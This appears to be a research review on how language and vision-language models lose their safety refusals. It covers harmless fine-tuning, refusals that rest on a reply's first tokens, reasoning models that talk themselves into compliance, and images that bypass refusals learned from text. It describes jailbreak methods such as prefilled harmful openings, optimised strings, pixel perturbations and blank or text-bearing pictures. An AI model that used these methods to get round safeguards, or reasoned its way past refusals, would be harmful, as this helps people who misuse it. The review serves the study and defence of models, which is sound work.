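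The kind of training data matters less than one might expect. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher violation rates in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B after training on school mathematics, on sorting film reviews by sentiment, and on code. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model, matters a great deal. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rises to a plateau at rates above 0.00005, and recommends a lower rate as a simple protection. In *DataRx* (2026), however, higher rates usually gave better results on the new task, and Mistral, which had the weakest initial refusals, lost safety even at 0.00002.

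### Forgetting, step by step

A training loss is a number that falls as a model's answers get closer to the desired ones. Let L be the safety loss, which is low when the model refuses what it should. Its gradient, g_safe, is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise the safety loss fastest. The loss on the new data has its own gradient, g_new. Training on the new data moves the parameters θ a small step against g_new:

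Δθ = −η g_new

Here η is the learning rate. The safety loss then changes by approximately

ΔL ≈ −η (g_safe · g_new) + ½ η² (g_newᵀ H g_new)

When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product g_safe · g_new is positive and the step improves safety as well as the new skill. When they conflict, the dot product is negative and the safety loss rises. *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing* (2025) uses this dot product to steer fine-tuning towards safer steps. H is the curvature of the safety loss, or how sharply the loss bends upwards in each direction.

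Successful safety training leaves a model near a minimum of the safety loss, where g_safe is close to zero. The dot-product term is then almost zero, whatever the new data contain. The curvature term remains, and it can't be negative at a minimum, so new training can only raise the safety loss or leave it unchanged. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals without teaching the model anything that opposes refusal.

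Consider a model with only two parameters, a and b, both zero at the minimum, and curvatures of 10 and 0.1:

L = ½ (10a² + 0.1b²)

Moving a by 0.1 causes damage of ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05. Moving b by 1, ten times as far, also causes damage of ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. Moving a by 1 would cause damage of 5, a hundred times as much. The damage therefore depends heavily on which direction the new training moves the model.

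*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a training run that starts in a harmless direction can bend into a sensitive one, because the gradient changes as the model moves. A random step would almost never hit a sensitive direction in a model with billions of parameters and only a few such directions, but the paper argues that real training steps are far from random. Under the paper's assumptions, the drift into sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. The damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with the fourth power of time, so doubling the length of a short run would multiply the damage by 16.

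The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes a model that starts out perfectly safe by its developer's standards, which no released model is. Springer and colleagues tested two parts of the theory on small models. They found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. They also scored how much an update overlaps with those directions, and the score mostly separated risky datasets from safe ones when they trained all the parameters, but not when they used LoRA.

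Guo and colleagues tested whether conflicting gradients are necessary to weaken refusals. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely each one's gradient resembled that of openly harmful training data, then trained Llama on the 100 least similar. The violation rate reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave a smaller benefit, and for the copy with 10,000 extra refusal examples, the data ranked safest did more damage than random data (70.6% against 63.4%). Conflict weakens refusals further, but most of the weakening occurs without the most conflicting examples. The curvature term predicts this, although even the lowest-ranked examples may conflict with refusal to some extent.

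Guo and colleagues found that the model still recognises harm after this "forgetting". Inside the damaged Llama, the signal for refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and higher. When they copied the undamaged model's final-layer activity into the damaged one, 96.9% of its preference for refusing returned. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the final layer's activity almost entirely determines the next word. It is better evidence that, after training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to return the violation rate to 0%. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same split between recognising harm and refusing, which also fits the earlier finding that models have separate internal signals for the two.

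### Refusals that rest on the first few words

Models write answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran harmful answers through versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B from before and after safety training, and measured how much the two versions' predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards.

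The first few tokens of a reply largely determine the rest. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When Qi and colleagues made the base version begin with a short apology and refusal, its share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base version had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining usually go on to decline.

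The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop partway through a harmful answer. People writing example answers don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful continuation, so the training never corrects one.

A simple product shows why this makes refusals easy to lose:

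chance of a harmful answer = chance of a compliant opening × chance of a harmful continuation after it

Suppose a model begins its response compliantly 0.1% of the time, and 90% of those openings lead to a harmful answer. The chance of a compliant opening followed by a harmful answer is 0.09%. If later training raises the chance of a compliant opening to 50% and changes nothing else, that combined chance rises to 45%.

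Qi and colleagues suggest how harmless data could weaken refusals. Chat models learn to begin harmless answers with stock phrases about being happy to help, but many fine-tuning datasets go straight to the answer. The model then predicts the first tokens badly, so training makes unusually large corrections there, which may also disturb the openings it uses to refuse. This explanation is consistent with how early most of the increase came when they trained Llama 2 on conversation summaries. Its violation rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% within ten steps and was 25.5% after more than 600.

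This also implies that a gentler start should prevent much of the damage. In repeated runs on the summaries, the violation rate ended at 23.4% on average. When Qi and colleagues started with a very low learning rate and raised it over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up, the rate ended at 3.8%, with no loss in summary quality. On a dataset of database queries, warm-up cut the rate from 15.4% to 3.3%. Nearly nine-tenths of the safety loss in these two experiments came from an abrupt start that a careful developer would avoid. Warm-up made no difference when the training data consisted of harmful answers.

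They then trained Llama 2 to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer, using 256 examples that each paired a harmful request with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training, the model learned to refuse at once, and in the rest it saw the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to break off and refuse. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's own original answers to preserve its ordinary behaviour.

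| Test | Original Llama 2 | With deeper refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Attacker supplies the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Attacker adds an optimised string of characters | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Plain requests, after fine-tuning on summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% |
| Plain requests, after fine-tuning on database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% |
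| Plain requests, after fine-tuning on harmful answers | 88.9% | 55.2% |

The figures are shares of harmful answers. The deeper training lowers one factor in the product above, the chance of a harmful continuation. If that chance were 5% instead of 90%, a model that opened compliantly half the time would give harmful answers 2.5% of the time. The retrained Llama 2 was only slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before retraining.

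*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, though it relies on the 2024 finding. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on GPT or Claude models because it requires the version from before safety training. Recognition of harm goes deeper than refusal, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless answers even well into an answer. The role of an answer's opening may also be changing, since some of Franco's confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5.1 opened with a refusal or a warning and turned harmful afterwards.

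### Training models to reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers and researchers often create them by training an existing chat model on worked solutions in mathematics, science and code, which contain nothing harmful.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested reasoning models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on 313 plainly worded harmful requests. The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the chat models they were built from. The scoring was strict for both versions, as an answer could count as harmful from level 2 on a five-point scale.

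The reasoning models could still identify harmful requests, correctly labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to classify them. In many cases, the models generated reasons not to refuse. One model, asked how to steal customers' card details, wrote in its reasoning that this was a problem, then that the user might be a security professional, and answered. Reasoning of this kind accompanied between 20% and 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. Yong and Bach found none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the training data of one of the models, s1.1, so it had not simply copied them.

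The internal activity of s1.1 in response to harmful requests leaned strongly towards compliance, whereas that of the chat model it came from leaned against it. The signal for perceived harm weakened after each excuse in s1.1's chain of thought. When researchers artificially strengthened that signal, the answers became less harmful. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) adds evidence of forgetting in the narrower sense, since training on mathematical reasoning disproportionately changed the neurons most important for safety.

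Reasoning can also weaken refusals without any change to the model's parameters. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested four sizes of Qwen3 with the chain of thought switched on and off. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe final answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, 31.7% to 40.8% and 16.4% to 18.9% in the next two, and 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest. Because the parameters were identical, forgetting can't explain the difference. Reasoning itself may also cause part of the safety loss in other reasoning models.

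Most of the evidence on jailbreaks, as opposed to plain requests, comes from models that also process images. *Think in Safety* (Lou, Li and colleagues, 2025) used three sets of jailbreaks to compare seven such reasoning models with the models they were built from.

| Reasoning model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | JailBreaKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | +29.0 | +33.8 | +27.9 |
| Mulberry-Llama | +11.6 | +26.3 | +7.5 |
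| R1-Onevision | +5.0 | +13.1 | +19.6 |
| Kimi-VL-Thinking | +6.6 | +13.8 | +11.4 |
| LlamaV-o1 | +3.6 | +15.5 | +7.9 |
| LMM-R1 | +3.5 | +2.0 | +6.1 |
| MM-Eureka | +0.8 | +0.5 | −3.2 |

The figures are changes in attack success rate, in percentage points. Twenty of the 21 are increases, and the average change is 11.5 points. Without one model, LLaVA-CoT, the average is 8.4 points. The median of all 21 changes is 7.9 points. MM-Eureka's attack success rate hardly changed, so training a model to reason doesn't have to make it much less robust.

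Lou and colleagues also tested whether the models noticed risks that nobody had tried to hide, such as a harmless-sounding question that becomes dangerous when paired with a picture. Reasoning sometimes helped. On one of these tests, Kimi-VL-Thinking's safety score rose from 25.0 to 35.9, although R1-Onevision's fell from 29.9 to 17.3. Adding reasoning can thus make a model easier to attack deliberately even when it makes the model better at spotting accidental dangers.

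### Safety examples in the training mix

Suppose a developer has 10,000 safety examples in a training mix of 100,000. If the mix grows tenfold and the number of safety examples stays the same, their share falls from 10% to 1%, so a batch of 100 examples would contain about one safety example instead of ten. These numbers are only illustrative, since most developers don't publish their mixes.

A rough model shows why the share could matter. Suppose the new tasks push the model away from its safest state with a constant force p, and safety examples pull it back with a force k times its distance x from that state. If safety examples make up a share s of the training, the model settles where the two balance:

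s × k × x = (1 − s) × p

The distance is 9p/k when the share is 10% and 99p/k, or 11 times as far, when the share is 1%. Because the safety loss grows with the square of the distance, it is 121 times as large at 1%. In practice, the push weakens as the model learns the new tasks, so the real effect should be smaller. It could even be negligible, because the model still trains on all 10,000 safety examples, which may be enough.

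A direct test of whether the share of safety examples determines how well refusals survive would keep the number of those examples fixed and add other training data. The nearest published experiment varies the number of safety examples instead. In 2023, Qi and colleagues mixed them into Alpaca, a dataset of about 50,000 harmless examples, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the result. The violation rate was 31.8% with no safety examples, 21.8% with 250, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000. The first 250 helped, but raising the share from about 0.5% to 2% made no clear difference, and the rate stayed well above the original model's 5.5%. This gives little support to the idea that the share alone is decisive. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original model had learned its refusals through reinforcement learning, and training it to imitate examples may not replace that.

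Other researchers needed far fewer examples.

| Experiment | New training | Safety examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | About 50,000 everyday instructions | 250 mixed in | Violation rate 21.8% instead of 31.8% |
| Yong and Bach | About 1,000 reasoning examples | 50 mixed in | More than 95% of harmful requests refused |
| Guo and colleagues | 100 everyday instructions | 10 afterwards | Violation rate back to 0% |
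| Guo and colleagues | 5,000 everyday instructions | 50 afterwards | Refusals restored |

Mixing old material into new training is known as replay. Yong and Bach's 50 examples probably did more than the 250 examples used in 2023 because they made up about 5% of the training and contained reasoning about safety, which matched the way the new model worked. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory in which the similarity of the data and the overlap between contexts also affect how much safety a model must give up to gain a new skill. Guo and colleagues added their examples after the harmless training, so no later training could weaken their effect.

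Replay has limits. *AsFT* (2025) found that two methods based on safety data worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Outside that range, harmful answers increased rapidly. According to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), more examples don't always help, and too many cause needless refusals. Restoring safety can also weaken the new skill, which *ThinkSafe* (2026) calls a "safety tax" on reasoning. A return to 0% doesn't make refusals durable, either. The copies of Llama and Qwen with extra refusal training had also scored 0% before 100 harmless examples undid that training.

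### From fine-tuned models to new releases

Almost all of these experiments take a finished model and add training that contains no safety examples. Companies often do the same when they adapt an open model to their own needs, so the evidence applies most directly to that case. Developers usually repeat safety training when they prepare a new release. Since 10 to 50 safety examples can reverse the damage in the experiments, thousands should normally prevent a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 75%. The experiments therefore don't show that a new release will lose its refusals because it has learned new skills.

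A new model could lose some resistance to adversarial prompts if its developer makes it by training a finished model further, whether for reasoning, a new tool or a warmer manner. For example, the developer of Kimi-VL trained it further to make Kimi-VL-Thinking, and attacks on the new model succeeded 7 to 14 percentage points more often. A model could also lose some resistance if other training stages follow the one that teaches refusals.

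Latif and colleagues could examine the second situation because the developers of OLMo 3, a fully open model, published versions from each stage of post-training. The model has two branches, Instruct for ordinary chat and Think for reasoning. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, and then reinforcement learning. In preference training, the model learns which of two answers is better. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests.

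| Share of unsafe answers | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Post-training made both branches much safer. But the Instruct model was safest after the first stage, and by the end its rate of unsafe responses on AILuminate had doubled. Preference training raised the rate in both branches, though reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench. The losses of one to five points in the Instruct branch are much smaller than those in the fine-tuning experiments, but they are as large as many of the declines in OpenAI's system cards. Gradual losses during later stages could therefore plausibly explain a modest regression in a new release.

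Other explanations also fit the OLMo figures. If the preference data rewarded answers to borderline requests, the later stages may have made the model refuse less by design. The gap between Think and Instruct doesn't measure the effect of reasoning, because the two branches used different data and objectives. Latif and colleagues also collected only one answer per request, from one small model family, and used plain requests instead of jailbreaks.

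OpenAI's releases show that training for reasoning doesn't have to weaken refusals if it includes reasoning about safety. GPT-5.2 Thinking was more resistant to known jailbreaks than its predecessor, although GPT-5.2 Instant was less resistant than its own. Dilution of safety training could explain the Instant result, but OpenAI has not published the training mix or any scores from intermediate stages of training.

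A developer could look for the cause by testing the model after each training stage, as Latif and colleagues did, with jailbreaks as well as plain requests. If the new model matched its predecessor straight after safety training and fell behind later, forgetting would be the likely cause. If it was weaker from the start, the developer could train two versions that differ only in their share of safety examples, to test whether that share affects refusals. The developer could also train the finished model on a few dozen safety examples. If this restored the lost refusals without making the model refuse more harmless requests, the later training had probably disrupted the model's ability to refuse without erasing it. If needless refusals rose as well, the examples might only have made the model more likely to refuse any request.

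## Why images get past refusals learned from text

Training a model to accept images can weaken the refusals it learned from text, as other harmless training does. It also gives users a new modality, or kind of input, that safety training on text never covered.

### How an image enters a language model

Developers build many open models that accept pictures by attaching an image encoder to a finished text model, called the backbone. LLaVA, a family of open models that appears in much of the research, is built this way.

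The encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each one into a list of numbers. It has usually learned to match pictures with captions and has never learned to refuse anything. If the numbers leave out a dangerous detail, later parts of the model can't react to that detail.

A connecting layer then converts these lists into image tokens, in the format that the backbone uses for words. Developers train this layer so that the backbone can describe the picture. Describing a picture of a weapon doesn't require the picture to produce the same internal activity as the word "weapon". The backbone may therefore be able to discuss a picture without triggering the refusals it learned from words.

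The image tokens enter the backbone beside the text tokens, where attention lets each token draw on those before it. Sometimes only the combination is dangerous, as when a vague question refers to a dangerous object in the image. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, describes attacks that combine image and text to get past checks that would work on either alone.

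Finally, the developer trains the assembled system on captioned pictures and on questions and answers about pictures. This joint training often changes the backbone's parameters, so it can weaken refusals even for text-only requests.

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the failures, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
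| Images shift internal activity away from where the model learned to refuse | Even a blank picture weakens refusals, and reversing the shift restores them |
| Joint training overwrote the refusals | The finished model also refuses fewer text-only requests |
| The model does not recognise the harm in the picture | It cannot answer questions about the dangerous detail |
| The harmful intent is less explicit | Refusals survive when the words still state the whole request |

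### A blank picture can be enough

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Liu, Shang and colleagues tested three models built on the text model Vicuna. They used 1,110 harmful requests that models could answer without an image, and varied only what accompanied the text.

| Unsafe answers | LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
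| Request alone | 1.91% | 0.68% | 4.13% |
| With a caption in words | 5.52% | 1.25% | 5.32% |
| With the original picture | 61.53% | 31.80% | 57.09% |
| With a noisy version of the picture | 57.21% | 32.88% | 55.29% |
| With a blank picture | 56.87% | 38.51% | 52.36% |

A blank picture hides nothing and adds no harmful content, yet it did about as much damage as the original one.

Liu and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity at the last input token. Prompts with and without pictures formed separate clusters. That alone proves little, since any model that registers the presence of a picture would show some separation. Their correction is a stronger test. Let h_text be the activity for the request alone, h_blank the activity with a meaningless picture, and h_image the activity with the real one. They replaced the last of these, while the model was running, with

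h_corrected = h_image + α (h_text − h_blank)

The difference in brackets estimates the effect of a picture's mere presence. Adding it back should cancel that effect while keeping the information about what the picture shows. At a strength of α = 1, one average correction reduced LLaVA 7B's unsafe answers from 61.53% to 5.41%, and a separate correction for each prompt reduced them to 3.15%. The model's score on a science test fell from 68.0% to about 66%. The separate corrections need much more computation. At α = 2, the model's answers deteriorated.

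This is good evidence that the shift caused the lost refusals in these models. But the words already stated the harm, so making the model's activity resemble its activity on a text-only prompt was enough to restore refusals. The experiment can't show whether the same correction would help when only the image reveals the harm.

These models are also old, and newer ones seem less fragile. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B, on 313 harmful requests. On most of the models, a plainly worded request rarely succeeded, with or without a harmless, unrelated picture. Pictures designed as attacks still raised the success rate substantially.

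### What joint training does to text refusals

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, trained Llama 2 7B Chat to accept images, after removing every training example whose text or image was flagged by a safety classifier. The attack success rate on text-only prompts still rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, while the model's other text skills barely changed. On the two text benchmarks, the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% (SorryBench) and from 10.9% to 58.1% (WildJailbreak).

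Its rate of needless refusals on a test of harmless text requests also fell, from 68.0% to 19.6%. The model had become less likely to refuse requests of any kind, as if joint training had raised its refusal threshold. Attacks with pictures succeeded against the finished model 96.2% of the time, but on different benchmarks, so the increase from 54.4% does not measure the effect of the pictures.

So overwriting does happen, but it can't explain why the same trained model refuses a request in words and answers it when a picture is added, because the parameters are the same in both cases. The three models Liu and colleagues tested still gave safe answers to more than 95% of harmful requests that had no picture.

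Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, tested whether refusals learned from text still work when a picture is present. They used LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. In each model, they found the direction d that leads from the average activity on harmless text to the average activity on harmful text that the model refused. This is close to the refusal direction described earlier. A prompt's position along it is

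s = (h − m) · d

where h is the activity for the prompt and m is the average for harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary τ beyond which the model usually refuses. Suppose that τ is 5 and that two harmful requests have positions of 9 and 6. If a picture moves both back by 2, the first is still refused at 7, but the second gets an answer at 4.

When researchers pushed the models' internal activity towards refusal on 50 harmless prompts with pictures, the models refused 68% to 92% of them. An equal push in the opposite direction produced refusals for 0% to 8% of the prompts, and one in an unrelated direction for 0% to 18%. The models were still able to refuse, but harmful prompts with pictures activated that ability less often than text prompts did. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of harmful text prompts lay beyond the refusal boundary, compared with 42.6% of the versions with pictures.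 In Llama 3.2 Vision, the share fell from 89.0% to 51.9%.

Joint training can thus weaken refusals in general, and adding a picture can keep a prompt from triggering those that remain. The measured positions are not enough to determine why a picture has this effect. The model might have failed to detect the harm, or detected it but rated the request as less dangerous.

### Seeing a hazard without acting on it

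Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, separated these possibilities with 60 pairs of pictures. The two pictures in each pair came with the same request and differed in only one small region, for example in the colour of a traffic light. No picture or request was harmful by itself, but the request was dangerous when combined with one of the two pictures. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B whether each combination was safe, and separately asked about the changed detail, for example whether the light was red.

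The models judged 78 dangerous combinations to be safe. In 61 of those cases, they answered the question about the detail correctly, and in 54 of the 78 they answered it correctly for both pictures of the pair. Guessing would get one picture right half the time and both right a quarter of the time. Failure to see the hazard therefore explains a minority of these mistakes.

Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues traced the information behind the models' verdicts by copying internal activity from the safe version of a prompt into the dangerous one, at one layer and set of tokens at a time, and checking whether the verdict changed. When the models judged correctly, this information was in the early layers' tokens for the image region that differed between the two versions. In the middle layers, it passed to the text tokens after the image. Between 54% and 70% of the way through the model, it reached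 the final input token, which determines the answer.

The failure occurred at the second step. When a model detected a hazard but did not classify it as unsafe, activity in the changed region of the picture looked normal, but activity at the text after the picture shifted only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as in correctly classified cases. When the question was about the detail itself, the corresponding shift was 75% to 85% of normal.

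The researchers then strengthened the text's attention to the image tokens that pushed it most towards "unsafe". On pairs they had not used to tune the method, this recovered 32 of the 59 hazards that the models had detected but not flagged, while the best alternative recovered 18. Since the stronger attention changed these verdicts, the weak link between text and image was at least part of the cause.

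"Seen" here means only that a model can find a hazard, such as a detergent pod on a child's saucer, when a question names it. The model may not notice the pod otherwise, and its attention to that region is lower during the safety question, which suggests that it often doesn't. The study also tests yes-or-no verdicts about everyday accidents in open models, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome a refusal.

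### Whether the intent is merely less explicit

A request can look more innocent when part of it is in a picture. MM-SafetyBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, pairs a text-only version of each request with a version that includes a picture. In some of the versions with pictures, the picture names an activity and the text only refers to it. Zhang and colleagues gave 972 such pairs to their four open models and two closed ones.

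| Harmful requests refused | Text only | With picture | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 41.56% | 0.62% | 40.94 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.35% | 4.01% | 26.34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.00% | 49.79% | 32.21 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 76.23% | 49.28% | 26.95 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.02% | 57.00% | 26.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.03% | 46.91% | 22.12 |

The average fall across the open models is 31.61 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues checked in two ways whether the picture versions were just vaguer. First, they asked GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash whether the two versions of each harmful request had the same intent, and the models said yes for 97% and 98% of them. But the models saw only the text of the picture version. Either that text already conveyed the whole request, so the picture hid nothing, or the models could not have known that the intent was the same.

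In the second, more useful check, GPT-5.4-mini compared the open models' answers to the picture prompts with the original wording of the requests. On average, 61.4% of the answers fully addressed the original request and another 31.0% partly did, so misunderstanding usually doesn't explain why the models complied. The check doesn't rule out that the models were less likely to refuse a veiled request than an explicit one.

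The blank-picture experiment is better evidence on this point because it left the harmful words unchanged. Vagueness therefore can't explain those failures, though it may well explain part of the fall on MM-SafetyBench.

The size of the fall is also uncertain. The 0.62% refusal rate for LLaVA in the table amounts to six refusals across all 972 picture prompts. Later in the same paper, LLaVA without any defence refuses 196 of 772 prompts from that set, or 25.39%. The two figures cannot both be right if the responses were scored the same way. If the later figures for all four models are correct, the average fall is closer to 19 points than 32.

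The content of the picture seems to matter in newer models. Chen and colleagues kept the harmful instructions the same but swapped the pictures between requests, so that no picture related to its request. This lowered the attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B by about 12 percentage points. They found no clear effect in the other models, or none they could interpret. In a single run on Gemma-3-4B, a difference in the padding and borders of the attack picture came with a 19-point gap. Results on image attacks may therefore depend on layout details that theories of safety training would not predict.

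### Benchmarks that repeat the harm in words

In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised the more basic objection that a model can often pass image safety tests without using the picture. They ran a safety classifier on four benchmarks. It classified 65.36% of the picture-text pairs in JailbreakV as harmful, and 65.00% when given only the text. The largest difference on any benchmark was 0.91 percentage points.

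They then built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 image-text pairs in which the text sounds harmless and the risk is visible only in the picture. One example pairs a picture of drugs and syringes with a question about how to get fast results from the equipment. Scores on this set were very different from the earlier ones.

| Share of safe answers | JailbreakV | VLSBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.07% | 6.60% |
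| LLaVA-1.5 7B, safety training on text | 95.75% | 13.99% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, safety training on pictures and text | 81.93% | 21.26% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 87.49% | 13.77% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, safety training on text | 98.93% | 67.42% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B, safety training on pictures and text | 99.82% | 78.39% |

Safety training on text alone looks like a complete solution on JailbreakV. On VLSBench, however, training with pictures works better for both models, though LLaVA remains unsafe with either kind of training. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two closed models of the time, also did badly, scoring 21.43% and 49.78% respectively.

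These scores need careful interpretation because an answer counts as safe only if it refuses or warns the user. A model that directly answers an innocent-sounding question fails, even if the user never asked for anything harmful. GPT-4o also helped select the pairs and graded all the answers.

Models often fail to combine two harmless-looking pieces of information even when both are in words, which suggests that pictures are not the main difficulty on VLSBench. Hu and colleagues replaced the pictures with captions in a sample of 200 pairs. Qwen2-VL's share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 22.5%, while InternVL2.5's fell from 17.0% to 11.5%. Llama 3.1 8B, a text model, gave safe answers to only 33.5% of the captioned pairs.

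This failure differs from the one in LLaVA, where a caption left refusals almost intact and a blank picture removed most of them. A new release could fix one failure and keep the other. If its developer tests it only on a benchmark that repeats the harm in the text, the score will be a poor measure of how the model handles dangers that appear only in the picture.

### Why pixels allow finer changes than words

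Words come in whole units, so an attacker who replaces one usually changes the meaning or leaves visible nonsense. A picture is made of numbers, which an attacker can change slightly without anyone noticing. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 takes pictures of 336 by 336 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 338,688 numbers.

Someone with access to the model's parameters can calculate how each of these numbers affects the model's tendency to refuse, and then shift all of them slightly in the most damaging direction. For small changes,

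effect on the model ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

where ε is the size of the change to each number and g is the model's sensitivity to it. If every sensitivity were only 0.0001 and every value moved by 0.03, the combined effect would still be about 1. Attackers can also optimise strings of text, but they have to jump between whole tokens instead of making tiny adjustments.

Zhang and colleagues tried a short attack of this kind on the four open models after repairing them with their method, MMAligner. The attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. All their percentages are multiples of five, so they probably used 20 prompts per model, and one success in 20 is compatible with a true success rate of almost 25%. They don't report results for the unrepaired models, so we can't tell how much of the resistance came from the repair.

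Such attacks mainly threaten open models, because the attacker needs the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues tested attack pictures that don't require them. Some present the harmful request as text inside the picture, and others spread it over several smaller pictures.

### Assembled models, native models and closed models

Some developers, including Google with its Gemini models, train a model on several modalities from the start instead of attaching an encoder to a finished text model. Such a model might connect a picture of a weapon more closely with the word, and so refuse both.

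Zhang and colleagues' figures only weakly support this idea. When requests came with pictures, the refusal rate was 22 percentage points lower for Gemini 3 Flash and 26 points lower for GPT-5.4-mini, both closed models. Relative to text-only requests, the rate fell by 32% for Gemini and 31% for GPT, only slightly less than for the better open models, Llama 3.2 Vision (35%) and Qwen2.5-VL (39%). LLaVA, another open model, lost nearly all its refusals.

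Native training may fail to close the gap because the examples used in post-training to teach a model what to refuse can still be mainly text. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of native training, since the models also differ in their safety training and in any safeguard classifiers around them. A fair test would give an assembled model and a native one the same safety training.

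Safety training can also fail to carry over to a new skill within a modality that the model already handles. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark of harmful requests, a model refused 78.0% of the time when answering questions about a picture and 9.7% when locating objects in it. If a developer added object location to an existing model, tests limited to question answering would miss the problem. Likewise, in the human-rated comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, successful attacks increased only for prompts with images.

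### Remedies and their costs

Zhang and colleagues compared several remedies on the same 772 harmful picture prompts. The figures below are averages over the four open models.

| Remedy | Refused | Judged harmless | Extra time per answer | Training (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 77.4% | None | None |
| Safety instructions added to the prompt | 73.6% | 97.9% | 0.004 seconds | 0.44 |
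| Separate model that checks and rewrites answers | 62.0% | 98.3% | 8.8 seconds | None |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on 200 examples | 67.3% | 88.7% | None | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning plus preference training | 91.9% | 94.6% | None | 6.3 |
| MMAligner | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | None | 0.1 |

Without any remedy, the models refused only 38.1% of the prompts, but a safety classifier judged 77.4% of the answers harmless. Refusals can therefore fall without an equal rise in harmful answers. Two of the simpler remedies come within about two points of MMAligner on the share of answers judged harmless, although one of them adds almost nine seconds to every answer.

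MMAligner trains a small set of added parameters on 200 pairs of text-only and picture prompts. For harmful picture prompts, it minimises a loss of roughly this form:

loss = a × log(1 + e^(τ − s)) + b × max(0, s − τ)²

The first term penalises harmful prompts that fall short of the refusal boundary τ, and the second stops the training from pushing them far beyond it. The training also keeps the activity for harmless picture prompts close to where it was. The method needs few examples because it moves harmful prompts to a boundary the model already has.

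The models' scores on two general picture tests fell by about 1.1% and 1.6%. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed below 4%. On a benchmark of everyday dangers that the training had not covered, refusals rose from 23.75% to 75.00%, well short of the 99.8% on familiar prompts. The scoring slightly overstates the method's success because it counts a reply that only describes the picture as a refusal. MMAligner cannot help with harms that the backbone never learned to refuse in text prompts, and it requires access to the model's parameters.

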